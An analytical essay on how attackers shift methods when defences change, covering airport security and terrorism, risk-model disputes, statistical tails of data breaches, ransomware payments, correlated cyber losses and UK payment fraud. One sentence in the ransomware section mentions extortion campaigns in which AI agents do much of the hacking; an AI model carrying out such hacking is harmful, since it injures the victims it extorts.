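Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security in a 2006 review, which CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports* summarises for the US Justice Department. On average, tighter security led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The combined effect was not statistically significant. Of the review's 28 findings on airport security, 12 showed a decrease, all in hijackings, and 13 showed an increase, all in other attacks.

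The five studies are not independent tests, because four used data from between 1968 and 1988 and Enders and Sandler co-wrote three. A non-significant combined effect is also compatible with a moderate rise or fall in the total, so it only weakly supports the claim of an exact one-for-one swap.

In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, so hijackers lost a favourite refuge in the same quarter that the detectors arrived. A variable that switches from 0 to 1 in early 1973 cannot separate the effect of the detectors from that of the agreement. It would also pick up any other cause of kidnappings and assassinations that began around then.

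State Department totals, which Sandler reproduces, allow a rough check on severity. Terrorists carried out 1,449 transnational attacks from 1968 to 1972, killing 404 people, and 1,997 from 1973 to 1977, killing 1,337. Deaths per hundred attacks rose from 28 to 67, as one would expect if attackers had switched from hijacking to deadlier methods. But the rise is too large for the detectors alone to explain. At the earlier rate, the later period would have had about 780 fewer deaths. Seven extra assassinations a quarter come to 140 over five years, and even at two deaths each they would account for only 280 of the 780. Hostage incidents may account for some of the rest, but terrorism was changing in many other ways.

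The fall in hijackings is well established, and there is good evidence that other attacks rose. It is much less certain how many other attacks replaced the hijackings. Groups that had already attacked aircraft shifted to some methods, targets and weapons, but their use of others fell. Criminologists call such a drop a "diffusion of benefits", meaning that a defence also reduces crimes it was not aimed at.

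### Should an attack probability be a fixed input?

Displacement causes trouble for a common formula in terrorism risk assessment:

risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences

Strengthening one target may change the probability of an attack on every other target.

How to model attackers' choices became a dispute in US policy on biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security had built a bioterrorism risk assessment that gave probabilities to the steps of an attack, including the terrorists' own choices. In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed the assessment and advised the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch its defences and pursue their own goals. The council also advised the department not to use the assessment for decisions until it had corrected the faults.

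Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defend probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). They argue mainly that every probability, whether it concerns a storm, a machine or a terrorist, depends on what the analyst currently knows. They treat expected consequences as a useful first indicator of risk, which analysts can revise as they learn more. They also warn that game theory, the main alternative, may give analysts insights into a game that differs from the real one.

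Brown and Cox reply that attackers act on their own knowledge, which the analyst may not have. They illustrate this with an invented record of two attack methods.

| Attackers | Method A: successes | Method B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups. Its overall success rate is low only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would conclude that A is the dangerous method, protect against it, and expect attackers who move to B to fail nine times out of ten. If everyone moved to B and each group kept its current success rate with that method, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29% to 49%.

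The example doesn't explain why elite attackers chose A in 1,000 of 1,011 cases if they knew B was so much better. Perhaps B was expensive, or good opportunities for it were rare. If so, the 91% success rate would not hold after a large move to B. The point about the bottom row still holds, because a success rate from past attacks depends on who chose each method as well as on how easy the method was.

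Attackers' success rate also depends on when they choose to attack. Brown and Cox consider an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success reaches some minimum. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 each day. An attacker who waits for at least 0.9 will attack on about one day in ten and succeed 95% of the time. Against an equally vulnerable target, an attacker who accepts 0.5 will attack on about half of all days and succeed 75% of the time.

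The two sides are close, because both can account for displacement. Ezell's group can estimate the probability of each attack again whenever defences change. Their critics want to derive that probability from a model of the attacker's choice, because experts may not guess it well. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes game models of this kind, in which the government chooses its measures and the terrorists then choose their attacks in response. Either approach avoids the worst mistake, which is to lower the success probability of the defended method and leave all the attack probabilities unchanged.

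### Two methods, one defence

An example with invented numbers illustrates that mistake. A hijacking succeeds with probability 0.8 and does 10 units of harm if it succeeds. A hostage-taking succeeds with probability 0.5 and does 14 units if it succeeds. The attacker picks whichever has the higher expected harm.

Before metal detectors, hijacking has an expected harm of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and hostage-taking 0.5 × 14 = 7, so the attacker hijacks. Detectors then cut a hijacker's chance of success to 0.2. Under the assumption that he will still hijack, a model predicts that expected harm will fall to 0.2 × 10 = 2. But he switches to hostage-taking, so expected harm falls only to 7, which is one sixth of the predicted reduction.

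If a share s of attackers switch, expected harm per attack is 2 + 5s, which is 4.5 when half of them switch.

Harm never rises above the original 8 in this example because an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible, and knows his options, has already chosen the worst attack available. Blocking it can only push him to something less harmful by his own measure. Displacement can increase the harm the defender counts when the attacker wants something else. For example, a hijacker who wants publicity or the release of prisoners may turn to a method that serves those aims equally well but kills more people. This would be consistent with Sandler's view that the replacements for hijacking did more harm.

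The example also shows why Golany and colleagues recommend spreading resources against an adversary. The detectors reduced hijacking's probability of success by 0.6. If the same money could buy a total reduction of 0.6 split in any way between the two methods, the best split would take about 0.39 off hijacking and 0.21 off hostage-taking. Both would then have an expected harm of about 4.1, and the attacker would gain nothing by switching. Spending the whole budget on hijacking leaves an expected harm of 7.

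### Fewer attacks, more tail risk

Displacement can have opposite effects on expected harm, which is an average, and on the largest attacks. Suppose harm from successful hijackings follows a power law with α = 3 above a threshold of 5 units, and harm from successful hostage-takings follows one with α = 2.4 above a threshold of 4. The mean of a power law is the threshold times (α − 1)/(α − 2), so the averages remain 10 and 14.

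The chance that a successful hijacking does at least 1,000 units of harm is then (1,000/5)^−2, or 1 in 40,000. For a successful hostage-taking, it is (1,000/4)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,300. Suppose there were 100 hijackings a decade before the detectors, and that afterwards 40 of the 100 attackers give up and the other 60 take hostages.

| Situation | Attacks | Expected total harm | Typical largest harm | Chance of at least one attack with harm of 1,000 or more |
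|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detectors | 100 hijackings | 800 | about 45 | 0.2% |
| Forecast that ignores switching | 100 hijackings | 200 | about 22 | 0.05% |
| After switching | 60 hostage-takings | 420 | about 45 | 1.3% |

The number of attacks falls by 40% and expected harm nearly halves, but the chance of a disaster is more than six times as high. That chance would fall below its old level only if more than 90% of the attackers gave up.

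An analyst would struggle to notice that the tail had become heavier. The typical largest attack in a decade does about 45 units of harm in both periods, because the heavier tail offsets the smaller number of successful attacks. The median successful attack is slightly less harmful than before. To detect the difference in α, the analyst would need a record several times longer or a separate fit for each method.

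The guarded method can also develop a heavier tail. Planners in the 1970s could reasonably have treated a hijacking as a hostage crisis in which the worst outcome was the loss of everyone on board. Sandler lists two later plots that did not fit this assumption. The hijackers of Pan American flight 73 in Karachi in 1986 intended to crash it into an Israeli city, and those who seized an Air France flight in Algiers in 1994 meant to crash it into Paris. Commandos stopped both. On September 11, 2001, hijackers carried out this kind of attack. Hijackings had fallen lastingly after 1973, but that decline did not show how much harm one hijacking could do once attackers used the aircraft as a weapon.

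### When attackers do not switch

Attackers can switch methods only if another method serves their purpose. Kidnappings and barricaded sieges give a group hostages and publicity, much as a hijacking does. But hijackers who only wanted to get to Cuba had nothing to switch to, and they probably account for some of the fall in hijackings. Thieves who want only money often have many alternatives, which helps explain why card fraud moved online after banks issued chip cards.

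Attackers also have to know about a defence before they will switch methods to avoid it. Passengers can see a metal detector, and would-be hijackers could read about the new checks before they bought a ticket. Undercover officers and secret informants give no such warning, so attackers are more likely to be caught by them than to avoid them, at least until enough attackers fail. Measures that do not change an attacker's prospects should have no effect. Sandler and colleagues found no discernible effect from international agreements against terrorism, many of which left enforcement to individual governments.

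Finally, the attacker must be willing and able to change, and many are not. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. Using data from 1994 to 2013, they found that attacks on US targets fell significantly both at home and abroad. Their explanation is that most anti-American groups are fighting local conflicts, and only a handful have ever operated in another country. However, the United States was also destroying al-Qaeda's training camps and pursuing its leaders then, so some of the fall abroad may have happened because groups were weakened rather than because they chose to stay at home.

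Enders recommends weakening the groups themselves. Freezing a group's money or reducing its numbers makes every kind of attack harder, so the group has no easier method to switch to. But he goes too far when he tells Bocchino that defensive policies do little to thwart terrorism, because defences have sometimes reduced attacks without much displacement. After Israel built its barrier in the West Bank, suicide bombings and other attacks fell with little apparent displacement, although in some places attackers turned to opportunistic attacks that needed less planning. *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, a thesis on radical environmental and animal rights groups in the United States, also found no displacement and some diffusion of benefits after government action against them.

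Attackers who stay with the same country or cause may still become deadlier. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, found that the share of attacks on US targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% before October 2001 to about 64% afterwards. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, the share still rose by a statistically significant 18 percentage points. It did not change significantly for attacks on non-American targets. But the share would rise without any group changing its methods if tighter security mainly stopped amateurs and minor attacks.

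A higher share of deadly attacks doesn't necessarily mean more of them. When the share rises from 23% to 64%, the number of deadly attacks rises only if the total number of attacks falls by less than about 64%. If the total halves, the number of deadly attacks increases by roughly 40%. The share of attacks that kill anyone does not determine α, and neither does the share that kill ten or more.

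## Data breaches and ransomware: does the distribution stay the same?

Airports introduced metal detectors on a known date, so researchers could compare hijackings before and after. Computer criminals change their methods all the time, so it is harder to tell whether a curve fitted to their past thefts still holds. Four studies have tested this on data breaches, in which hackers, employees or accidents expose personal records such as card numbers, passwords or medical files. The studies draw on overlapping data, mostly from the United States, but two found the distribution of breach sizes stable and two found its tail getting heavier.

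### Four studies of breach size

*Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analysed 956 breaches from 2000 to November 2008. The number of breaches grew faster than exponentially until July 2006 and then levelled off. Breach sizes followed the same distribution before and after that date, a power law with α = 1.7 ± 0.1 above 70,000 records, and it was much the same for businesses, schools, governments and hospitals. A frequency model can still work when only the rate of breaches changes.

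With α at 1.7, the total number of stolen records should grow as time to the power of 1.4, even if breaches don't become more frequent. A period ten times as long would contain about 25 times as many stolen records. The Internet could therefore seem to become more dangerous even if attackers don't change.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, merged two databases and studied the 619 breaches worldwide that exposed more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. The rate held steady at about 76 breaches a year, but α fell from 1.57 to 1.37. They also found an upper limit on breach size, estimated at about 200 million records, and expected it to rise.

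Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached the opposite conclusion using 2,253 US breaches of all sizes, reported between 2005 and September 2015. Of the more than 20 distributions they tried, only the log-normal passed their goodness-of-fit test. They found no trend in the size or frequency of breaches, and argued that heavy tails alone can produce alarming headlines. For example, one industry report's figures, after a correction, implied that exposed records rose 282% from 2012 to 2013. In simulations with no trend, a rise of that size occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

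*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019), the newest of the four, covers 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records from 2005 to September 2017 and separates them by cause. For hacks (electronic theft by outsiders), α fell from 1.6–1.7 before 2007 to 1.3–1.4 after 2015. It stayed roughly steady for accidental disclosures, lost or stolen devices and thefts by insiders.

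| Study | Breaches | Period | Fitted curve | Tail exponent α | Heavier over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956, mainly US | 2000–2008 | Power law above 70,000 records | 1.7 | No |
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2016 | 619, worldwide | 2007–2015 | Power law above 50,000 records, with an upper limit | 1.57, falling to 1.37 | Yes |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2,253, US | 2005–2015 | Log-normal, all sizes | Varies with size | No |
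| Wheatley and colleagues, 2019 | 1,713, US | 2005–2017 | Power law above 25,000 records, hacks only | 1.6–1.7, falling to 1.3–1.4 | Yes, for hacks |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the minimum breach size used in the fit. Breaches of more than 50,000 records make up less than a tenth of the 2016 worldwide database but contain 99% of the exposed records. A curve fitted to breaches of every size mostly describes small ones, and the median malicious breach in the Edwards data exposed 3,141 records. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their log-normal model fits less well above a million records.

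A log-normal also has no single α, because it behaves like a power law whose exponent rises with size. With the estimates for malicious breaches, that exponent is about 1.3 at 50,000 records and 2.0 at 100 million. Two teams could therefore report different exponents for the same data if they fitted the tail above different minimum breach sizes.

Edwards and colleagues checked large breaches separately and again found no trend. But only 93 malicious breaches in their data exposed 500,000 records or more. If α had fallen by 0.2 over the decade, it would have averaged about 0.1 lower in the second half than in the first. With 46 or 47 breaches in each half, that difference is roughly one standard error, so the test could easily have missed a decline of that size.

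Truncation, which means giving the curve an upper limit, matters less. The limit accounts for the absence of even larger breaches, so the fitted α is slightly lower. In the 2016 study it lowered the estimate for the whole period from 1.51 to 1.47, and in the 2019 study it lowered the recent estimate from 1.35–1.40 to 1.3. These changes are too small to explain a fall from 1.7. The 2019 study also used the same untruncated curve throughout to track hacks over time, so its trend does not come from a change of model.

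Mixing causes matters more. Edwards and colleagues put 469 hacks into one "malicious" group with 282 thefts by insiders and 30 cases of card fraud. If only the hacks were getting larger, the other 40% of the group would dilute the trend. Mixing can also create a trend. In the 2019 data, the overall rate of breaches was flat while hacks became more common, so the combined tail would have grown heavier even if the size distribution for each cause had stayed the same.

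Disclosure laws complicate all these data sets. By January 2015, 48 of the 50 US states required organisations to disclose breaches, and the others followed by 2018. Hospitals must report any breach of more than 500 medical records, so medical breaches may be overrepresented. A new law can add many small breaches to a database, which lowers the typical size and can hide growth in the largest breaches. Edwards and colleagues and the 2019 team both suggested looking for a jump in the data when a new law took effect, but neither did so.

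Stricter laws could also make the tail for hacks look heavier without any change in the thefts, by forcing companies to disclose very large breaches that they sometimes conceal. Uber, for example, hid the theft of data on 57 million people for a year. But the laws also cover lost laptops and accidental leaks, which did not show the same trend.

A simple count supports the finding about hacks. Hacks exposing more than 10,000 records became about 8% more frequent each year, and those exposing more than a million about 19%. Over the nearly 13 years of data, that amounts to about 2.8-fold and 11-fold growth, so the share of hacks above 10,000 records that also exceeded a million roughly quadrupled. A fall in α from 1.65 to 1.35 implies the same change, with that share rising from 5% to 20%. The count uses the same breaches as the fitted curve, so it is not independent evidence, but it does not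 depend on choosing a power law.

The tail could have become heavier even if hackers did not become more skilful. Large web companies and social networks had gathered far more data in one place than anyone had before, so a hacker using the same methods as earlier hackers would have stolen more from them. These companies accounted for 5.7 billion of the 7.9 billion records that hackers took, and their median breach exposed 6 million records, compared with 60,000 at other businesses outside finance.

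### What happened after the forecasts

In February 2016 Wheatley and colleagues put the largest possible breach at about 200 million records and expected this limit to reach roughly 300 million within five years. That December, Yahoo disclosed that hackers had stolen data on 1 billion accounts. In October 2017 it raised the number to 3 billion, ten times the limit forecast for 2021. Wheatley and colleagues also expected the worldwide total of exposed records to double to about 4 billion within five years, but by September 2017 US organisations alone had lost more than 10 billion.

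The Yahoo theft took place in 2013, within the period the 2016 model covered. It was the largest event of that period, and the model failed partly because nobody outside Yahoo knew about it. The paper had noted that Facebook held data on 1.4 billion people and that its statistical method could not rule out a theft on that scale. The number of accounts a company holds was a better guide to the largest possible loss than the sizes of past losses.

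Edwards and colleagues estimated probabilities instead of a limit, including a 16.2% chance of a breach of at least 130 million records in the three years to September 2018. Yahoo's disclosure, at 3 billion records, far exceeded that size. Exceeding 130 million records was not surprising, but extending their fitted curve to 3 billion gives a chance of well under 1%.

Their model had done better on a shorter test. They fitted it to breaches up to September 2014 and simulated the next twelve months. In that year, thieves took 80 million records from the health insurer Anthem, 37 million from the dating site Ashley Madison and 21.5 million from the US government's personnel office. The year's total fell within the model's 95% range, although only about 1% of the simulations included two breaches as large as Anthem's and Ashley Madison's.

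The 2019 forecast is harder to score. In the second quarter of 2018, Wheatley and colleagues predicted how many records hackers would steal from US organisations in the second half of the year. Their median was 0.5 billion, with about a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. They report an outcome of about 4.5 billion and call it close to the median, but it is nine times the median and not far below their 90th percentile of 5.4 billion. The figure may be a misprint for 0.45 billion. Either number falls within the forecast, which was so wide that one half-year's result could hardly have contradicted it.

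### From records to money

The tail can look quite different when analysts measure losses in money, which is how insurers pay for them. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* cites two estimates of how cost grows with breach size. Cost rises as size to the power of 0.76 in the estimate that covers moderate breaches, and to the power of 0.3 in the one that includes larger breaches.

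If cost grows as size to the power c, a loss reaches y only when the breach reaches a size proportional to y^(1/c). The tail exponent for money is therefore

α_money = 1 + (α − 1)/c

If α is 1.35 for records, the first estimate gives an α of 1.46 for money and the second gives 2.17. The average loss is finite only in the second case. These calculations ignore the wide variation in cost between breaches of the same size, which can make the tail heavier.

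Directly measured financial losses are also heavy-tailed. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) reports on 963 malicious data breaches in Advisen, a commercial database of losses, with a mean loss of $19 million and a median of $0.5 million. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, studied complaints to the French Gendarmerie up to April 2019, of which 60,985 reported a financial loss. For losses above about €10,000, α was 2.24, which implies a finite mean and infinite variance. A more traditional estimator gave about 2.0, with a range from 1.7 to 2.8, and the mean is infinite at the lower end of that range. The study found no clear trend in the number of large losses over nearly four years.

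### How ransomware changed

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals demand payment for the key. Early gangs charged every victim about the same, so they could earn more only by infecting more computers. The ransom was around $300 for both CryptoLocker, which spread in 2013, and WannaCry in 2017.

From about 2018, gangs such as Ryuk broke into the networks of particular companies and set each demand according to what the victim could afford, often after looking up its revenue. In late 2019 a gang called Maze began copying victims' files before encrypting them, and published the files of those who refused to pay. Companies with good backups had been able to restore their files without paying a ransom, but backups could not prevent a leak.

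A curve fitted to ransoms of a few hundred dollars would have had almost no tail. There were a few early signs of larger ransoms, such as the $17,000 that a Los Angeles hospital paid in 2016. But the curve would have assigned a negligible probability to the $4.4 million that Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, paid in 2021, or to the $75 million that an unnamed company paid in 2024, the largest known ransom. The new pricing raised the maximum ransom from what a computer user would pay to recover files to what a large company would pay to stay in business. The number of attacks did not indicate that this increase was coming.

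An analyst who saw companies buying better backups in 2018 could reasonably have expected fewer of them to pay ransoms. Leak threats would have undermined that forecast, because criminals adapted to backups by demanding payment to keep stolen data private as well as to decrypt files.

### Police action and refusal to pay

The best yearly totals of ransom payments come from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. The 2023 total was a record, at about $1.25 billion. In December 2023 the FBI seized websites belonging to the BlackCat gang, and in February 2024 police from several countries took over the systems of LockBit, then the most active gang. BlackCat's partners still attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. Its parent company paid $22 million, and BlackCat's leaders disappeared with the money.

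Ransomware payments fell to $892 million in 2024, nearly 30% below the record, and were flat in 2025. Chainalysis had traced about $820 million for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, compared with $813 million in its first figure for 2024. The 2025 figure is 8% below the current 2024 figure, but Chainalysis adds payments as it identifies more of the criminals' accounts, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million.

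Meanwhile, the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%. The share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that Chainalysis credits better responses by victims, closer attention from regulators and action against the gangs. Those changes overlapped, so the totals cannot show how much each one contributed.

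A frequency model would have done badly in 2025. An analyst who knew in advance that attacks would rise by 50%, and assumed that the average yield per attack would stay the same, would have forecast about $1.34 billion in ransom payments, roughly 50% more than the likely total. Extending the gradual decline in the share of victims who paid would have helped a little, but it pointed to a share above 50% for 2025, and the actual share was little more than half that. An analyst who ignored the number of attacks and repeated the previous year's total would have been nearly right, by luck.

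The distribution of payments also changed shape. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports that the median payment rose by 368% to $59,556. If attacks rose by half and the share of victims paying fell from about 63% to 28%, about a third fewer victims paid. With total payments flat, the average payment rose by about 50%, far less than the median. We would expect this if victims facing small demands had mostly stopped paying while a few very large payments still dominated the total. A curve fitted to 2024 payments would have given the wrong median within a year.

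By contrast, in the security company Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid, close to the average of the past four years. The median payment was $769,000, about 13 times the Chainalysis figure. The two sources probably count different victims, since Sophos surveys organisations, while blockchain tracing also picks up small payments. The Chainalysis rate also appears to depend on the number of attacks that gangs claim, which they can exaggerate to seem more dangerous. The collapse in the share of victims who pay is therefore less certain than the flat total.

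Criminals seem to be adjusting their ransom demands again. The median demand in the Sophos surveys fell from $2 million in the 2024 report to $1.3 million in 2025 and $698,000 in 2026. Cheaper attacks, including extortion campaigns in which AI agents do much of the hacking, could make smaller victims worth pursuing.

### One flaw, many victims

The attack on Change Healthcare disrupted pharmacies and hospitals that the criminals did not attack. Insurers call these correlated losses, because one cause produces many losses at once. Such losses violate the independence assumption behind the formula 1 − (1 − q)^n.

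If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, it expects 10 claims, and the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. The risk changes if half of each company's chance of a breach comes from a program they all use. Each year there is then a 1% chance that criminals find a flaw in the program and break into half of the companies. Each company's risk is still about 1% and the insurer still expects about 10 claims, but there is now a 1% chance of around 500. Selling more policies to users of the same program does not spread this risk.

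In 2023, criminals used a single flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. A database that lists each organisation separately shows thousands of moderate breaches, which makes the rate look higher and the tail lighter. A database that treats the theft as one event shows a single enormous loss. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* allows either approach but favours separate entries, provided that analysts keep the links between them.

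Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that shared a cause. From over 5,000 claims, they identified more than 150 events with at least two victims each. Insurance limits and deductibles hide the full economic loss, so they measured an event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year. The four events in their data that cost roughly $1 billion or more all ranked among the ten largest by this measure, but one of them, the 2024 attack on the car-dealership software company CDK Global, ranked seventh. Another of the four, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, resulted from a faulty software update, not an attack.

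A power law with α = 1.74 fits these events well, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. A log-normal fits about equally well, but Henderson and colleagues chose the power law because they wanted a worst case, and used it to estimate how often larger events would occur.

| Size compared with the MOVEit theft | Average estimated wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4 years | 3 years |
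| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

They estimate that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would cost up to $200 billion and conclude that insurers could bear such a loss once in two centuries. The standard deviations and the averaging are both reasons for caution. Each wait is an average over 10,000 resampled records, and records with very long waits dominate it. If one record implied a wait of 20 years and another 400, the average wait would be 210 years, but the average yearly chance would be 2.6%, or one event in about 38 years. Clauset and Woodard avoided this problem in their terrorism study by averaging probabilities.

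The longer history does not fit the estimates well. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber events since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million each in 2025 dollars. Nine cost at least $10 billion, ten times a $1 billion estimate for MOVEit. The fitted curve predicts about one event that large in that time. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses on the list fell between 1998 and 2004, when worms and viruses spread around the world, and that only three of the nine came later. Three is still more than the curve predicts for the later period, and their explanation implies that the process changed.

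The early loss estimates may be too high. Johansmeyer collected 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles that don't explain their method. Ten of the 24 events have only one figure or several copies of the same one. Better data might shrink the apparent break after 2004.

If the figures are roughly right, even separate events cluster in time. In an earlier version of the count, published in War on the Rocks, 2003 alone accounted for nearly $120 billion of the $310 billion in losses since 1998. Hacks also cluster, but less strongly. If they arrived independently at a steady rate, the variance of their half-yearly counts would equal the mean. In the 2019 breach study, the variance was about twice the mean in 2005 and 3.5 times the mean by 2017. A model that assumes independent arrivals will therefore predict too few very bad years and too few quiet ones.

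Defenders' reactions may limit the largest losses. In 2017, as news spread of NotPetya, a destructive program that cost an estimated $10 billion, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers by hand. Henderson and colleagues expect such reactions to keep real catastrophes below their worst case. The limit depends on how fast an attack spreads, since companies must hear about it in time to disconnect.

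## Payment fraud: chip cards, impersonation and cloned voices

Payment fraud produces far more events than hacking or terrorism. UK banks recorded 4.06 million cases in 2025, and their trade body publishes losses by type of fraud every six months, so analysts can soon check their forecasts. Banks have also changed their defences at known times, most clearly when they replaced magnetic-stripe cards with chip cards.

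### Chip cards

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code each time, so a thief can't reuse an old one. UK banks issued chip cards in large numbers from 2004 and soon required a PIN with them, which made stolen cards harder to use in shops. But customers buying online or by phone give only the details printed on the card, so the chip doesn't protect those purchases.

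The table gives losses on UK cards in millions of pounds. The figures for 2016 and 2025 come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), and the earlier ones come from the industry bodies that preceded UK Finance.

| Type of card fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 | 37 | 5 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114 | 54 | 50 | 96 | 110 |
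| Cards stolen in the post | 73 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 3 |
| Online, phone and mail order | 151 | 328 | 221 | 432 | 424 |
| Accounts opened or taken over | 37 | 47 | 23 | 40 | 54 |
| Total | 505 | 610 | 341 | 618 | 595 |

Losses from lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell from £187 million in 2004 to £64 million in 2008. Over the same period, online, phone and mail-order fraud more than doubled, and total card fraud rose by 21%. Counterfeiting also rose at first, because banks had kept the magnetic stripe on chip cards. Criminals copied it and used the duplicates in countries whose machines did not read chips. Counterfeit losses fell only after 2008, which UK Finance attributes to the spread of chip technology around the world.

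Losses from lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by £123 million, while losses from online, phone and mail-order fraud rose by £178 million. Online shopping was booming, so some of that rise would have happened without chips, and it is hard to tell how much was displacement. Online, phone and mail-order fraud made up 30% of card losses in 2004, 54% in 2008 and 71% in 2025.

By 2011 total losses had fallen to 44% below their 2008 level, after banks added password checks to online purchases and improved their software for spotting suspicious purchases. By 2016 losses were higher than in 2008. Card spending has grown since then, so losses per £100 spent fell from 8.4p in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025.

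A US rule change in October 2015 shifted the cost of counterfeit card fraud to whichever party, the shop or the bank, had not adopted chips. According to Federal Reserve figures, fraud on in-person card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016. Fraud on remote payments rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so the total increased by roughly 6%. A forecast that lowered in-person fraud and left remote fraud unchanged would have predicted a fall in the total.

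### Persuading victims to pay

Criminals can avoid card security by persuading the account holder to send the money. UK banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Losses from it rose 19% to £576 million in 2025, while losses from payments the customer did not authorise fell 5% to £703 million.

The mix of scams has changed too. In 2020 more than half of APP losses came from scams that divert a payment, where the criminal sends a false invoice or poses as a company's chief executive, the police or a bank. By 2025 these made up just under a quarter. UK Finance thinks warnings and publicity helped, and says checking whether the account name matches the intended payee can catch diverted payments. That check does not stop a seller who gives a real name and never delivers the goods. Losses from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams, where the victim means to pay the person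 who turns out to be a criminal, rose 35% to £437 million in 2025.

This looks like displacement, but some of the rise is old fraud that has only recently been discovered. UK Finance counts a loss when the bank confirms it, and victims of investment scams can take years to realise they have lost their money.

In October 2024 the UK began requiring banks to reimburse most APP victims for up to £85,000. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), an independent review found that the policy had reduced losses in its first year. UK Finance's total still rose, but it covers more kinds of payment, and losses might have risen further without the policy. The rule does not cover international payments, where APP losses rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025. Criminals may have switched to international payments because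 of the rule. However, more than half of the increase came in 2024, when the rule applied for only three months. Losses on Faster Payments, the main domestic system the rule covers, also rose by 20% in 2025.

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives the most recent figures, which are for the first half of 2026. Total losses rose 8% on a year earlier and APP losses rose 22%. Unauthorised cases, which had reached a record in 2025, fell 17%. The 8% rise implies losses of about £611 million in the first half of 2025, but UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) put them at £629 million. A forecaster therefore also has to allow for revisions of a few per cent.

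The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints of online crime to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a supplier or an executive, accounted for $3.0 billion. Credit card and cheque fraud accounted for $283 million, although people have little reason to report a fraudulent card payment to the FBI if their bank has refunded it.

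### A few victims, most of the money

The average loss per IC3 complaint in 2025 was $20,699, but averages for fraud are misleading. In older IC3 data that Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median $575. They assume that losses follow a power law, in which case the largest fraction P of losses makes up a share

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

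of all the money lost. The gap between the mean and the median in the IC3 data implies an α of about 2.05. The top 1% of victims then bear about 80% of the losses. With α at 2.32, Florêncio and Herley's figure for household wealth in the United States, the top 1% hold 33%.

The 80% figure depends on the choice of curve, since α comes from only two numbers, the mean and the median. A log-normal with the same mean and median gives the top 1% about 42% of the losses. Under either curve, a survey has to include enough of the worst-hit victims to estimate total losses well, and most surveys reach very few of them.

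Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people about fraud in a country of 200 million adults. Each dollar a respondent reports adds $200,000 to the national estimate. If 20 people are victims and each lost $500, the estimate is $2 billion. If one of them lost $50,000 instead, the estimate is $11.9 billion. The next year's survey might include no such victim, and newspapers could then report an 83% fall in fraud even though actual losses had stayed the same.

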